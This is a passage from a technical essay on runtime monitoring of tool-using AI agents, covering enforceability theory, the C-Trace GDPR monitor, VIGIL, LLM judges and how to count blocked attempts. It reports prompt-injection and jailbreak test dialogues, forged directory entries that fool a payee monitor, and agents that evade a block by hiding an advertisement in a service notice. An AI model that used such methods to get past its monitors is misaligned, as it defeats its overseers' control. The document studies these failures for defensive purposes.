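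Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can enforce every policy that static analysis can. Their monitor has access to the program's code, so it can run the static analysis as soon as the program loads. A monitor that sees only an agent's tool calls cannot do this, so the conclusion does not apply to it. Static analysis also has a practical advantage, since a monitor may detect a violation only after the program has done work that someone then has to undo.

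A program rewriter must produce a program that always satisfies the policy and, if the original program already satisfied it, behaves equivalently to the original.

Rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file in a directory that an untrusted program can list. The program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and no general method can do that in finite time. A rewriter can avoid the comparison by changing the listing operation to leave out the file. The program then can't react to the file, and its behaviour doesn't change if it would have ignored the file anyway.

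The same technique works for agents. If a shop doesn't want its agent to favour VIP customers, it can remove the VIP label from the lookup tool's results, so that nobody has to work out whether the model would have used it.

Hamlen and colleagues also correct Schneider's earlier account, whose conditions admit some policies that no monitor can enforce. One example is a rule that a program must perform a certain action before it terminates. If the program tries to terminate too early, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot prevent the violation. A shop would have this problem if it required its agent to offer every customer a human contact before ending the conversation.

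A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor can detect that the declaration was false, but by then two programs are using the resource, and the service may be unable to take it back from either.

More powerful monitors can enforce more policies. Hamlen and colleagues describe *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. If all runs are finite, an edit automaton can enforce any computable policy on individual runs by holding back every action until the end, then releasing or discarding them all. A coding agent can work similarly if it edits a private copy of the software and someone decides afterwards whether to accept the changes. This wouldn't suit the shop's agent, which has to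 send messages to customers before it can get their replies.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) extends Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

The *lockout policy* forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the policy by refusing logins until that time has passed.

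The *delivery policy* requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Suppose a request arrives and the clock ticks three times without a delivery. The trace still complies, but a fourth tick would break the policy, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. Halting the program after the third tick doesn't solve the problem, because the delivery might still have arrived in time.

Both policies are safety properties, but they differ in the event that causes the violation. A login breaks the lockout policy, and a clock tick breaks the delivery policy. Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold:

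- every violation occurs at an action that the monitor can prevent;
- an algorithm can determine whether the trace so far could still belong to a compliant run;
- the empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet, satisfies the policy.

A monitor for the shop's agent can observe a customer's message withdrawing consent but can't block it. It can still enforce a ban on marketing email after the withdrawal, because the violation would be sending the email, which the monitor can block. It can't enforce the 30-day erasure deadline by blocking the agent's actions, because the agent would violate the deadline by failing to act in time. The shop needs something that can act, such as a scheduled job that erases the data on day 29.

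Basin and colleagues also consider a policy that requires a system to respond to a failure by undoing its earlier actions in reverse order. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, a second failure may occur while the system is still undoing its actions, which breaks the policy before the monitor can act.

### Policies about sets of runs

The automaton for confidential data rejects every external send after the agent has read the contract, including an order for printer paper. The organisation probably cares more about whether the contract influences what the agent sends. One trace can't always show this, because the answer depends on what the agent would have sent if the contract had been different. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such information flow enforce a stricter policy that also rejects some harmless runs.

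Clarkson and Schneider use the term *hyperproperty* for a policy about a set of runs. A trace property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. Each member of a hyperproperty is a complete set of runs that a system is allowed to have, so artifact A satisfies hyperproperty H if and only if Runs(A) ∈ H. Any trace property P is equivalent to the hyperproperty whose members are all the subsets of P. Some hyperproperties, such as a limit on average response time across all runs, cannot be rewritten as trace properties.

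Removing some of an agent's possible runs can't make it violate a trace property it satisfied before, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer restricts the system to outputting the secret bit, it violates the policy, even though every remaining run was possible before. An organisation that restricts an agent therefore can't assume that the agent still satisfies every policy it satisfied before.

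### Two loan applicants

Consider an invented lender whose agent decides on small loans. The agent must approve applicants with a credit score of 660 or more and decline those with a score below 620. Between these limits it may decide either way, provided that it checks the applicant's income and records a true reason from an approved list. Two applications produce these runs:

| | Application 1 | Application 2 |
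|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 640 | 640 |
| Income | €32,000 | €32,000 |
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 2 years |
| Time in current job | 6 years | 6 years |
| Loan requested | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Sex | Female | Male |
| Income checked | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Declined | Approved |
| Recorded reason | Short credit history | Stable employment |

Both runs comply with the lender's credit rules. At a score of 640, the rules leave the decision to the agent, which checked each applicant's income and recorded a true reason for each decision. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either run alone. The unequal treatment appears only when the reviewer compares the two runs and notices that both reasons apply equally to both applicants.

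An equal-treatment rule could require the same decision in any two runs in Runs(A) whose applications differ only in sex. This resembles *observational determinism*, a hyperproperty that Clarkson and Schneider discuss. It requires that if two runs look the same to an ordinary user at the start, they continue to look the same.

No test of individual traces can be equivalent to the equal-treatment rule. Consider three agents that handle only these two applications:

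- An agent that declines both satisfies the rule, so the test must pass the run that declines the woman.
- An agent that approves both satisfies the rule, so the test must pass the run that approves the man.
- An agent that declines the woman and approves the man breaks the rule, but the test has already passed both of its runs.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, note that the standard logics for writing rules about the order of events can refer to only one run at a time. They propose HyperLTL, a logic in which a rule can refer to several runs at once.

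The comparison is harder to interpret if the agent's decisions are partly random. Suppose it approves 70% of applications like these, whatever the applicant's sex. Two matching applicants will still get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). This agent breaks the strict equal-treatment rule, but one mismatched pair doesn't show that it treats women worse than men.

The lender may prefer a rule that the probability of approval must not depend on sex. It can test this by submitting each application many times. If the agent approved the man's application in 140 of 200 runs and the woman's in 110, the difference would be 15 percentage points, about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

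Two real applicants rarely differ in only one respect. The lender can create such a pair by copying an application, changing the applicant's sex and running the same version of the agent on the copy. An auditor who has only the records of past runs can't do this and has to look for roughly similar applicants.

The lender could also replace the equal-treatment rule with a stricter rule that the agent must never see the applicant's sex. This is a safety property, and a reviewer can check it from a single trace that records everything the agent read. The lender can enforce the rule in advance by removing that field from the application, much as the rewriter removes the secret file from the listing. Two applications that differ only in sex will then look identical to the agent, so only chance can cause different decisions. But a first name may still reveal a real applicant's sex, so the rule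 gives real applicants less protection than this suggests.

Another option is to treat all of the lender's decisions in a year as one long run. A monitor could then store earlier applications and raise an alarm when a new decision conflicts with one of them. Equal treatment of the people who actually applied becomes a safety property of that run. This policy is weaker than the original rule because, when a woman applies and no matching man does, the monitor can't detect that the agent would have treated such a man differently.

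### When one run is not enough

Most of the behaviour policies that Kaptein and colleagues list, such as human approval before external actions and a limit on the number of steps, are safety properties. A complete and accurate trace is enough to determine whether a run complied with them. Other questions require more evidence:

| Question | What one run can show | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
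| Does the agent always get approval before external actions? | A violation, but not that the answer is yes | The artifact |
| Does the shop honour erasure requests within 30 days? | Often only that a customer made a request | A trace that continues until the erasure or the deadline |
| Does confidential data influence what the agent sends? | Sometimes an obvious leak, such as a copied paragraph | The artifact, or runs with different confidential data |
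| Does the agent treat applicants equally regardless of sex? | The decision for one applicant | The artifact, or at least one matching run, and many runs if decisions are partly random |
| Do fewer than one in 10,000 dialogues break the consent rule? | Whether this dialogue broke it | Many runs |
| Does the agent's registration name an owner? | Nothing | The registration |

Some policies require that an agent be able to do something, such as transfer a customer to a human. A single run with a successful transfer shows that the agent can do this, but no number of runs without a transfer shows that it can't, because the customers in those runs may not have asked for one. If no run includes a transfer, the reviewer has to check whether the artifact includes a way to make one.

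## Turning an agent's run into a compliance verdict

For many policies, one trace is enough to decide whether the agent complied, but only if it shows which events are consents, disclosures or marketing. A chat log doesn't come with these labels. Kahani and colleagues built a system, C-Trace, that adds them and then checks the labelled trace against four rules from the GDPR.

### From a conversation to labelled events

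C-Trace sits between the agent's loop and the services that run its model and tools. It turns each step into one of the six kinds of event listed earlier, such as a user message, a tool call or a consent. It then labels the event with the categories of personal data it carries, such as an email address or date of birth, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing.

A program called an extractor finds the personal data by searching messages and tool arguments. The purposes come mainly from a policy file that the shop writes in advance. This file assigns customer lookups, refunds and service notices to support, orders to sales, and marketing emails to marketing. If a customer names another purpose in a request, C-Trace adds it. The file also lists the data each purpose needs. Support and sales need an email address and an order number, while marketing needs only an email address.

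For each event, C-Trace:

1. labels the data categories;
2. labels the purposes;
3. adds the event to the trace;
4. checks the four rules;
5. forwards the event, removes unnecessary data from it and checks it again, or blocks it.

### Four rules as formulas

Let C(e) be the data categories of event e, and U(e) its purposes. Let D be the set of purposes that the shop has declared, L the set of purposes that need no consent, and N(p) the data that purpose p needs. A dot stands for a field that can have any value. A trace e₁, e₂, …, eₙ complies if it satisfies these rules for all i and j:

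- **Consent:** before an event processes personal data for a purpose that needs consent, an earlier event must record consent for that purpose. For every c ∈ C(eᵢ) and p ∈ U(eᵢ), if eᵢ processes c and p ∉ L, then eₖ = Consent(·, p, true) for some k < i.
- **Purpose limitation:** every purpose must be one that the shop has declared, so U(eᵢ) ⊆ D. Exporting a customer's address to an analytics service breaks this rule because the shop hasn't declared analytics as a purpose.
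- **Data minimisation:** a tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs. If eᵢ is a tool call, C(eᵢ) must be a subset of the union of N(p) over all p ∈ U(eᵢ). Adding a date of birth to a refund lookup breaks this rule.
- **Erasure:** after a request to erase person s, no event may disclose s. If eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) and j > i, then eⱼ must not disclose s.

All four are safety properties, so C-Trace can report a violation as soon as it appears.

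Writing the rules as formulas also makes their gaps easier to find. As written, the consent rule accepts any earlier consent for the same purpose, even another customer's, which matters if one session involves several customers. It also accepts consent that the customer has since withdrawn. A shop could fix both problems by requiring that the consent came from the same customer and has not been withdrawn.

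### The marketing email, event by event

In event 4 of the refund dialogue, the agent looks up the customer. The call carries an email address and an order number, and its purpose is support. Support is a declared purpose that needs both pieces of data and doesn't need consent. Nobody has requested erasure, so the call passes all four rules.

In event 8 of the sign-up dialogue, the customer claims to have consented to marketing the day before. In event 9, the agent tries to send the marketing email. Marketing is a declared purpose, and it needs the email address, so the call satisfies purpose limitation and data minimisation. The erasure rule doesn't apply.

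For the consent rule, C-Trace searches events 1 to 8 for a marketing consent. Event 8 is a user message that mentions one, but it is not a consent event, so C-Trace blocks the call and records the rule, the event number, the data involved and the decision to block.

C-Trace keeps two versions of the trace. The *accepted trace* contains only the events that C-Trace let through. The agent continues from this version, and C-Trace uses it to check later events. The *audit trace* contains every event that C-Trace observed, including those it blocked, along with its verdicts. After the sign-up dialogue, only the audit trace shows that the agent tried to send a marketing email.

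### Three versions of the same policy

Kahani and colleagues wrote the policy in three languages. The Python version runs alongside the agent and blocks events. The Rego version uses a common language for authorisation rules, so an outside auditor can apply the policy to a stored trace with standard software. The third version is in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "at some earlier time", and the existing monitor MonPoly can check it.

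In this logic, the erasure rule is □(erasure(s) → □¬mentions(s)), where □ means "always from now on". For monitoring, the team rewrote each rule to refer to past events. MonPoly reports a violation when an event mentions s after an erasure request for s.

The Python and Rego versions found the same violations at the same events in all 720 traces the team compared. In a separate comparison, the Python and temporal-logic versions agreed on all 400 traces. This agreement is good evidence that the Python program implements the written policy. But all three versions receive the same labels, so these comparisons can't show whether the labels are right.

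### 1,600 attack dialogues

The team tested C-Trace on four agents, which worked for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 aimed at each rule. Half of the attacks were variations on a few seed requests, using tricks such as role play and false urgency. The other half opened with a prompt from a published collection of attacks and then named the tool the agent should use.

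All four agents used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the team set them up not to refuse requests. The team wanted to measure the monitor's protection alone because a model's refusals can disappear after an update. The results without a monitor therefore don't show how often an ordinary agent would break the rules.

The team compared C-Trace with a keyword filter that blocks calls containing certain types of sensitive data, and with Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data in text. Adding up the results for the four agents gives these totals:

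| Rule under attack | Successful attacks out of 400, no monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 318 | 313 | 311 | 0 |
| Purpose limitation | 239 | 197 | 220 | 0 |
| Data minimisation | 306 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Erasure | 170 | 163 | 163 | 0 |

The filters work best on data minimisation, because the unnecessary data is visible in a single call. They hardly help with consent, because a marketing email looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. The keyword filter blocked 98% of the bank's ordinary dialogues, since a bank has good reason to ask new customers for identity documents. Presidio raised false alarms in at most 2% of harmless dialogues, and C-Trace raised none.

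C-Trace's zeros are useful as a check for programming errors, but they don't show how C-Trace would perform in a real shop. A separate program decides whether each attack succeeded. For consent attacks, it searches the accepted trace for a marketing call without an earlier marketing consent, but C-Trace has already removed exactly those calls. The two programs share no code for this decision, but they read the same events and policy file and apply almost the same test. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that, with exact labels, C-Trace detects every violation by construction. The filters' failures are more informative, because they show that three of the four rules require information about earlier events or the purpose of a call.

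### When labels go missing

To find out what happens when the extractor makes mistakes, Kahani and colleagues randomly deleted data labels from C-Trace's view of the dialogues. The program that judged the attacks still saw the correct labels. The table gives the highest percentage of violations that C-Trace missed for any of the four agents:

| Labels deleted | Consent | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Erasure |
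|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% |

A missing label can let a marketing email through because the consent rule checks only the data categories in C(e₉). If the extractor misses the email address, C(e₉) is empty and event 9 passes, even though the rule is evaluated correctly. Purpose limitation is unaffected because it doesn't use data labels. The shop could protect the consent rule in the same way by requiring consent for every marketing call, whatever data the call seems to carry.

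Spurious labels cause false alarms. When the team added them at a rate of 10%, C-Trace wrongly flagged up to 16% of harmless dialogues. At a rate of 50%, that figure rose to 54%.

Real extractors may do worse than these results suggest, because their errors aren't random. An extractor that doesn't recognise "ana at example dot com" as an email address will miss it every time, and a customer who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. Kahani and colleagues note that their test leaves out some ways real extractors fail, such as changes in language.

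The test also left the purpose labels intact, although these can be wrong too. The policy file classifies service notices as support, which needs no consent. If the agent puts an advertisement in a service notice, C-Trace will probably allow the notice unless the customer's request mentioned marketing.

### Mislabelled tools and forged labels

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the labelling step separately from the logic. They wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before an irreversible action, and applied them to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. On 483 attack sequences from the STAC benchmark, MonPoly and two other monitors all flagged the same 347.

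The labels were less reliable. The team classified tools by searching their names for keywords. One keyword for approvals was "ack", which also appears in "Slack", so the program labelled some of the messaging service's tools as approvals. Fixing this and a similar error, without changing the rules, raised the detection rate for successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a separate check against 54 tool names labelled by hand, the program classified 47 exactly right.

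An attacker can also forge the information that a label depends on. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on one of their more specific rules, which flags a bank transfer if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. They took 403 runs that the rule had flagged and planted a line in each that looked like a directory entry for the attacker. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs.

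They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rule detected as many attacks as before. C-Trace uses the same principle when it accepts consent from the shop's ledger but not from the chat. Neither defence helps if an attacker can tamper with the ledger or the account database.

### Disagreement about what a rule means

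Even accurate labels don't determine what a legal rule requires. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the relevant GDPR articles, but not their own formulas, and asked it to judge 251 violations from the unmonitored runs. It agreed that 88% were violations. Agreement was 100% for erasure, 99% for data minimisation and 91% for purpose limitation, but only 71% for consent.

The team attributes the low figure for consent to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. That is plausible, but the judge was gpt-4o-mini, which also ran the agents, so some of the disagreement may be due to judge error.

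Human reviewers disagree as well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people judge whether the agent had complied in each of 120 customer-service runs from the tau2-bench benchmark. Both had the written policy, but they agreed on only 65% of the runs. They then met and decided that an agent complies if the final state is correct, even if it made and corrected missteps along the way. Agreement rose to 74%.

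Their criterion suits a policy about outcomes, but not one that forbids an action even if the agent later reverses it. An organisation has to decide which way to read its policy before anyone can write the formula. The formula then applies that reading consistently, whether or not it is the right one.

### Checking a run against written instructions

Someone has to write C-Trace's rules by hand. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a system that derives rules from the documentation of *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load for a particular job. VIGIL works in three steps:

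1. A program turns the agent's tool calls into events, each with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status, and a shortened copy of the output.
2. A language model translates the documentation into formal rules, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run.
3. A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, checks each rule against the events and identifies any event that breaks it.

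One example comes from software for self-driving cars. The agent estimates how the camera moved, uses this estimate, M, to find moving objects in a video, and validates the final result. The rules also require the agent to validate M before using it. In symbols, if event eᵢ uses an estimate x, some earlier event eⱼ must have validated the same x. The agent validated only the final result, so the step that uses M breaks the rule. A checker that accepted any validation in the trace could miss this violation.

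Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs, 72 of which contained violations according to human reviewers. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that decide on one proposed action at a time, and with a language model that read the whole trace. They also tested VIGIL without the step that extracts the values of arguments. The table converts their reported percentages into counts where necessary:

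| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| VIGIL without argument values | 46 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL uses the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to translate the documentation into rules, so the model was more useful for this than for judging runs directly. Without the argument values, though, VIGIL found slightly fewer violations than the model did on its own, so the solver doesn't explain the whole improvement.

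The test conditions favoured VIGIL because the team excluded runs with ambiguous documentation or too little evidence in the trace for a verdict. An organisation can't discard such cases. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL found 99.3% of violations and the model judge found 99.0%.

Some of VIGIL's errors came from the translation. One skill had a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. VIGIL also missed a violation that happened inside a script, because the trace recorded only that the agent had started the script.

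The model translates the documentation again for every run, so the same sentence could become different rules in two runs. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for each skill to save time. Storing them would also let someone read and approve a rule before it is used, and a careful reader might notice that "bulk" was missing.

The team also ran VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills. It raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one case, a skill from the software company Databricks told the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check didn't return the required result, but the agent continued.

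### Language models as judges

Many organisations give a language model the transcript and ask whether the agent complied. How well this works depends on what the model sees and what it has to do. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. When the judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 34–76% of the runs whose faults left the reply unchanged. It flagged fault-free runs just as often, since its input was the same with or without the fault. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

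The support desk was a simple, scripted environment. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a more varied test, in which a judge with the full transcript and the grading program's source code missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules and model judgements had together found. With the server's logs added, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The fixed rules found these violations by comparing the arguments of tool calls, which a program does reliably. The test can't measure how many violations the rules themselves missed.

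Long traces are also a problem for model judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that model judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. The judges had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a run in which an agent republished copyrighted health information. A DeepSeek model judged the run safe three times under the original policy, but unsafe under two rewordings that were meant to preserve its meaning. A formula avoids this problem once it is written, but VIGIL's calendar error shows that the wording can still cause errors when the policy is translated into a formula.

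A judge can agree with people on most runs and still miss most violations if violations are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three language models agreed with human reviewers on 24 of 30 runs, but found only one of the five violations they had found. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with the reviewers on 25. A judge can also be too strict. Im found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when given the policy, rejected 40 of 55 fully correct runs.

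Fixed rules can raise many false alarms too. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 29.3% of harmless runs in AgentDojo. They also found only 23.6% of the unsafe runs in the R-Judge benchmark. Most of the problems in R-Judge concern the meaning of text, such as unsafe medical advice, and a rule about the order of tool calls cannot determine whether advice is dangerous.

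It therefore makes sense to use a program for conditions such as order, amounts and recipients, and a language model for questions about meaning. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, divides the work this way. Its model judge checks, for example, whether a disclosure contained the right information and whether the agent promised an outcome it couldn't guarantee. For each requirement, the judge must give a verdict, cite an event in the trace and provide supporting evidence. A reviewer can then look up the event and correct a false alarm. A missed violation is harder to find, because the reviewer may have to read the rest of the trace.

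## Whether an attempted violation counts

When C-Trace blocks the marketing email in the sign-up dialogue, Kahani and colleagues label the dialogue "blocked". If the model had refused the request itself, they would have labelled it "model-refused". Neither label shows whether the run broke the consent rule, which depends on whether the rule forbids only sending the email or also trying to send it.

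An *attempt* is an action that the agent issued toward a forbidden result, whether or not the action took effect. This definition does not depend on what, if anything, the agent intended.

### Six ways the request can end

Suppose again that a customer asks for marketing email and the shop has no consent on record. The table applies two versions of the rule to each outcome:

| What happens | Example | "Must not send" | "Must not try to send" |
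|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declines | It tells the customer to tick the opt-in box first | Complies | Complies |
| The agent asks permission | It asks a manager whether the customer's word is enough | Complies | Complies |
| A monitor blocks the call | The agent calls the email tool, and the monitor stops the call | Complies | Violates |
| The call runs but has no effect | The email tool returns an error because the address is malformed | Complies | Violates |
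| The agent retries in altered form | After a block, it puts the offer in a service notice | Depends on whether the notice goes out | Violates |
| The agent completes the violation | The email reaches the customer | Violates | Violates |

The trace in the third row violates "must not try" but complies with "must not send". A marketing call without earlier consent always violates the first rule, but it violates the second only if the call takes effect. If the agent can send email only by issuing a call, every run that satisfies "must not try" also satisfies "must not send", but not the other way round.

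A monitor can enforce "must not send" by blocking the call, but it can't enforce "must not try", because the agent has already made the attempt by the time the call reaches the monitor. In Basin and colleagues' terms, an attempt is an event the monitor can only observe. To find attempts, the reviewer needs a record that includes blocked calls, such as C-Trace's audit trace.

Tool calls that had no effect can be counted as violations without anyone noticing. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports 234 violations by an airline agent running without these checks. Ten of them were cabin class changes that broke no other rule, and the airline's own tool had rejected six of those ten because the flight dates were missing. Leaving out all ten lowers the measured reduction in violations from 25.6-fold to 24.5-fold. The difference hardly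 matters here, but it could matter for an agent that makes many malformed calls.

An altered retry is the hardest outcome to judge. An agent that removes the offer and sends an ordinary service notice has corrected the problem that caused the block, while one that moves the offer into the notice has evaded the block. To tell which happened, the reviewer has to compare the second call with the reason the first was stopped, but Nian and colleagues point out that many logs omit the first call.

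### Two agents with three violations each

Suppose an organisation tests two agents behind the same gate, a monitor that can block their calls. Each agent makes at most one forbidden call per run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs with a forbidden call | 12 | 3 |
| Forbidden calls that the gate blocks | 9 | 0 |
| Completed violations | 3 | 3 |
| Attempt rate | 12% | 3% |
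| Completion rate | 3% | 3% |
| Expected violations per 100 runs without the gate | 12 | 3 |

If *a* is the attempt rate and *b* is the share of attempts that the gate blocks, the completion rate is *a*(1 − *b*). This is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03 for agent A and 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 for agent B.

If a report counted only completed violations, the agents would appear equal. If the gate failed for a day on which each agent handled 1,000 tasks, A would commit about 120 violations and B about 30. This estimate assumes the agents behave the same way without the gate and every forbidden call takes effect.

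The gate probably doesn't recognise the kind of forbidden call that B makes. If it had a 75% chance of stopping each of B's calls, as it did for A's, the chance of missing all three would be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The organisation can prevent most of A's violations by changing the agent, but for B it should probably start by changing the gate.

The attempt rates differ by nine percentage points, which is about 2.5 standard errors with 100 runs each, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The organisation should count runs with attempts separately from the total number of forbidden calls. Otherwise an agent that repeated one blocked call five times would look as bad as an agent that made one forbidden call in each of five runs.

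### The case for counting attempts

When a gate prevents a violation, the good result is evidence about the gate but provides little evidence about the agent. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested agents on projects whose steps users requested out of order. An agent was not supposed to repeat finished steps, carry out cancelled ones, or start a step before its prerequisites were complete. In one version, a gate refused such actions, logged the attempts and told the agent that the work had not gone through.

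A trivial program that attempted every requested step, with no memory of earlier ones, scored 99% with this gate. Qwen3-235B, a language model, completed 38% of the projects without error with only the conversation to go by, and 98% with the gate. Anyone who saw only the gated scores would have trouble telling the model from the trivial program.

Counting only completed violations is reasonable when judging the agent and its gate as one system, if customers only use the agent with the gate. But that verdict depends on the gate staying in place and covering every route. Three of agent A's calls got through, and an organisation may later give the agent a new tool that the gate doesn't cover.

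Attempts can also help predict violations where there is no gate. When Zhang, Kweon and Han applied their gate to airline tasks from tau2-bench, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. A gate helps most when an agent makes many forbidden calls, and the log of refused attempts shows which agents do.

Blocked attempts do not exactly predict what an agent will do when nothing blocks it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments. In one version the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 made forbidden calls in 82% of runs with blocking and completed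 violations in 41% of runs without it. The same model never advised breaking the rules when it had no tools, so its blocked calls predicted its behaviour much better than its text did.

The gap between 82% and 41% is hard to interpret because something besides the blocking seems to have differed between the two versions. Yu and colleagues state that the model received the same observations in both, and they turned off random sampling, so its first call should have been the same. In their published example, however, it tried to transfer $2,000 in one version and split the payment into two $1,000 transfers in the other. The experiment supports treating blocked calls as a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that half of them would have become violations.

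### The case against counting attempts

A blocked call may be the normal way to ask for permission, because some systems have no separate tool for requesting approval. For example, an agent might call a refund tool, and if the amount is large, the system pauses the call until a manager decides. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts required approvals as interventions, along with denials, sandboxing, and redirecting an agent to save its work before its budget runs out. The system it describes intervened in 94.8% of policy-violating events, but the share it refused may be lower. The paper's sample code for scoring a trace counts only denials, so it could produce a lower figure from the same log.

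Many other blocked calls are errors rather than attempts to do something forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool calls, classifies the calls it stopped in tau2-bench. They include 551 invalid calls, nearly all by telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's device. Another 572 lacked authorisation, including 338 that would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation. The checker can also be overcautious. In a second benchmark, 13% of the stopped calls used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands, so it stopped them regardless of what they would have done.

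The organisation can record why the gate stopped each call. A call routed to a manager is a request, and should not count as an attempted violation if the policy allows such requests. A malformed call should be counted as an error, unless it was also aimed at a forbidden result. A call to change a customer's account without confirmation still counts as an attempt. Sorting the calls this way takes more work, but that doesn't justify discarding all the blocked calls.

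Another objection is that a third party may have planted the instruction. Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden text telling agents to email their customer list to an outside address. The shop's agent reads the page and tries to send the list, but the gate blocks the email. It seems unfair to put this attempt in the same category as one an agent made without outside influence.

The objection is right about who deserves the blame, but the run still contains an attempt. The shop needs to know that a web page can make its agent try to give away the customer list, because the next such page might make the agent use a route that the gate doesn't cover. If the shop also records where the instruction came from, it can account for blame by reporting attempts made under attack separately from attempts made during ordinary work.

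An agent may also not have known the rule. If the shop has configured the gate to enforce the consent policy but left the policy out of the agent's prompt, the agent may first learn of it when a marketing call is blocked. Its behaviour after the block is then more informative than the block itself. *AgentLTL* distinguishes models that "listened", by abandoning a call after a warning, from models that "insisted", by repeating an equivalent call on the next turn. Models insisted after 0.16% of warnings about taking the wrong branch of a procedure and 4.08% of warnings about arguments.

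These low rates suggest that a clear refusal usually stops an agent from repeating the same call, but they don't show that the agent gives up on the forbidden result. An agent that moved the offer into a service notice would have abandoned the original call, so it would presumably count as having accepted the refusal.

A completed violation counts even if the agent didn't know the rule, because the customer receives the unwanted email either way. For attempts, an organisation could record every forbidden call but treat a call as more serious if the agent had already seen the rule or had an earlier call blocked.

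### What the law of attempts adds

Criminal law has long had to decide how to treat unfinished violations. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, defines attempts in section 5.01, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*. According to the treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, an attempt generally requires the purpose of committing the crime and a "substantial step" toward it. Most federal courts apply the doctrines in section 5.01, and many states have adopted the section in whole or in part.

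A criminal attempt requires a substantial step that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a casebook chapter, reprints the 1974 appeal of Roy Mandujano, who took $650 from an undercover officer to buy heroin. He left, came back about an hour later without heroin, and returned the money. The court upheld his conviction for attempted distribution because asking for and accepting the money was a substantial step.

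The comparison helps with several of the outcomes in the table:

- **Where an attempt begins.** Courts require conduct partly to avoid punishing thoughts. By analogy, a draft of the marketing email, or a remark in the model's reasoning about sending it, would not be enough. A call to the email tool is well past preparation, because the agent has nothing left to do and only the monitor prevents the result.
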